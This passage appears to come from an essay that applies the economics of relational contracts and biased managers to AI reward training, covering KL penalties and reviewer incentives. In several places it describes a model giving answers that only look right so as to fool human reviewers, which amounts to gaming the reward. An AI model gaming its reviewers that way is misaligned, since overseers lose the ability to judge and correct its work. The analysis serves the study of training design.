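Employers also reward good work that no court could verify. A manager who recognises it can pay a bonus at her discretion. Such arrangements are called *relational contracts*, and they can enforce themselves because the parties expect to keep dealing with each other. *Gaming and Strategic Ambiguity in Incentive Provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2009), an early draft of the work on random contracts, cites a 1994 paper by Baker, Gibbons and Murphy as part of the literature on them. The draft also cites Canice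 Prendergast's point that discretion lets an employer reward an activity only when the circumstances called for it.

The employer has to lose more by breaking her promise than by keeping it. Suppose she has promised a $1,000 bonus, and the relationship earns her $150 a year more than she could get by paying on the measure alone. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, that advantage is worth $1,500, so she pays. At 20 per cent it is worth only $750, so she doesn't. A better measure can also undermine the promise. If it cuts that advantage to $80 a year, she would break her promise even at 10 per cent.

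Human reviewers can judge a model's work as a manager judges an employee's, but without the ongoing relationship between employer and employee. The designer doesn't need a reputation for keeping promises, because the model can't resign. When training scores each answer separately, the model also has no incentive to behave well on one answer to earn rewards on later ones. A reviewer's disapproval affects the model only if the designer uses it in further training.

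So the remedy depends on whether reviewers can recognise V, and an answer that only looks right may fool them. Reviewers are also agents with their own incentives. Thiele analyses a principal who hires a supervisor to measure an agent's work and then has to motivate the supervisor too, since she can't contract on the supervisor's effort either. Paying reviewers for each comparison may encourage them to rush.

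Designers have one advantage over employers, which is that they can revise a reward function and retrain from an earlier version of the model, whereas an employer can't make workers forget what they have learned. Knowing what to revise is difficult, however. Liu and colleagues suggest looking at which features have the most weight in the worst-case reward. But in their traffic simulation, acceleration had the most weight during training and the distance between cars had the most in the final evaluation, so it isn't obvious which one a designer should fix.

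### Agents who already care

If an employer can't measure part of a job well, she can hire people who value that part. Many economists have concluded that she should choose people who share her preferences, but Chaigneau and Sahuguet argue that she should sometimes choose someone who cares more than she does about the badly measured part.

In their model, a manager gives a share a of a budget to profit and the rest to environmental projects. She would choose α if she had no bonus, while the firm's preferred baseline is a*. As in Baker's 1992 model, she knows how much her decision will affect each measure before she makes it. She chooses

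a = α + (b₁p₁ − b₂p₂)/c

where b₁ and b₂ are the bonuses on the two measures, p₁ and p₂ are how strongly each measure responds to money this time, and c is how much she dislikes departing from α. The firm has a similar dislike, k, of departing from a*. Let ρ₁ and ρ₂ be the correlations between the measured and real effects of money on profit and on the environment. If all the standard deviations are 1, the best manager has

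α = a* + (ρ₂ − ρ₁)/(3c + k)

Suppose a* is 0.5, c and k are 1, ρ₁ is 0.9 and ρ₂ is 0.1. The table compares the best manager with one who shares the firm's baseline.

| α | Bonus on profit | Bonus on environment | Average share to profit | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 1.152 |
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 1.165 |

The manager's environmental bias offsets the pull of the profit bonus, so the firm can raise that bonus and still get the division it wants on average. The gain is small in this example. The firm would get a surplus of 1 with no bonuses and a manager who shared its baseline, so the bonuses account for most of the improvement.

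The firm should choose a manager who shares its baseline if she has no useful private information, or if the measures are either perfect or unrelated to real results. Chaigneau and Sahuguet use the model to explain why firms that profess environmental aims give their executives weak environmental bonuses, a practice critics call window dressing. Their explanation is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if the firms were insincere.

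The economic model also applies to training with a KL penalty. The starting model corresponds to α, and the penalty to the manager's dislike of departing from it. A designer who expects the reward to give too little weight to candour could therefore start with a model that is more candid than she wants and let training reduce the excess. But the size of the reduction depends on the strength of the penalty. If c fell from 1 to 0.5 in the second row and the bonuses stayed the same, the average share going to profit would rise from 0.50 to 0.70.

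The evidence on instilling values is mixed. Varied safety training reduced wider misconduct in Anthropic's study, but the study did not test a deliberately biased starting point. Jose and Stastny's results with invented documents also suggest that a designer can't rely on a model's stated values to determine its starting point.

She also has to instil those values through training, which needs its own measure. If reviewers reward answers that merely sound candid, the starting model will have the wrong bias. The economic model also treats a manager's preferences as fixed, whereas reward training changes the same parameters that hold whatever values the AI model had. Once training ends, nothing moves the AI model back towards its starting point.
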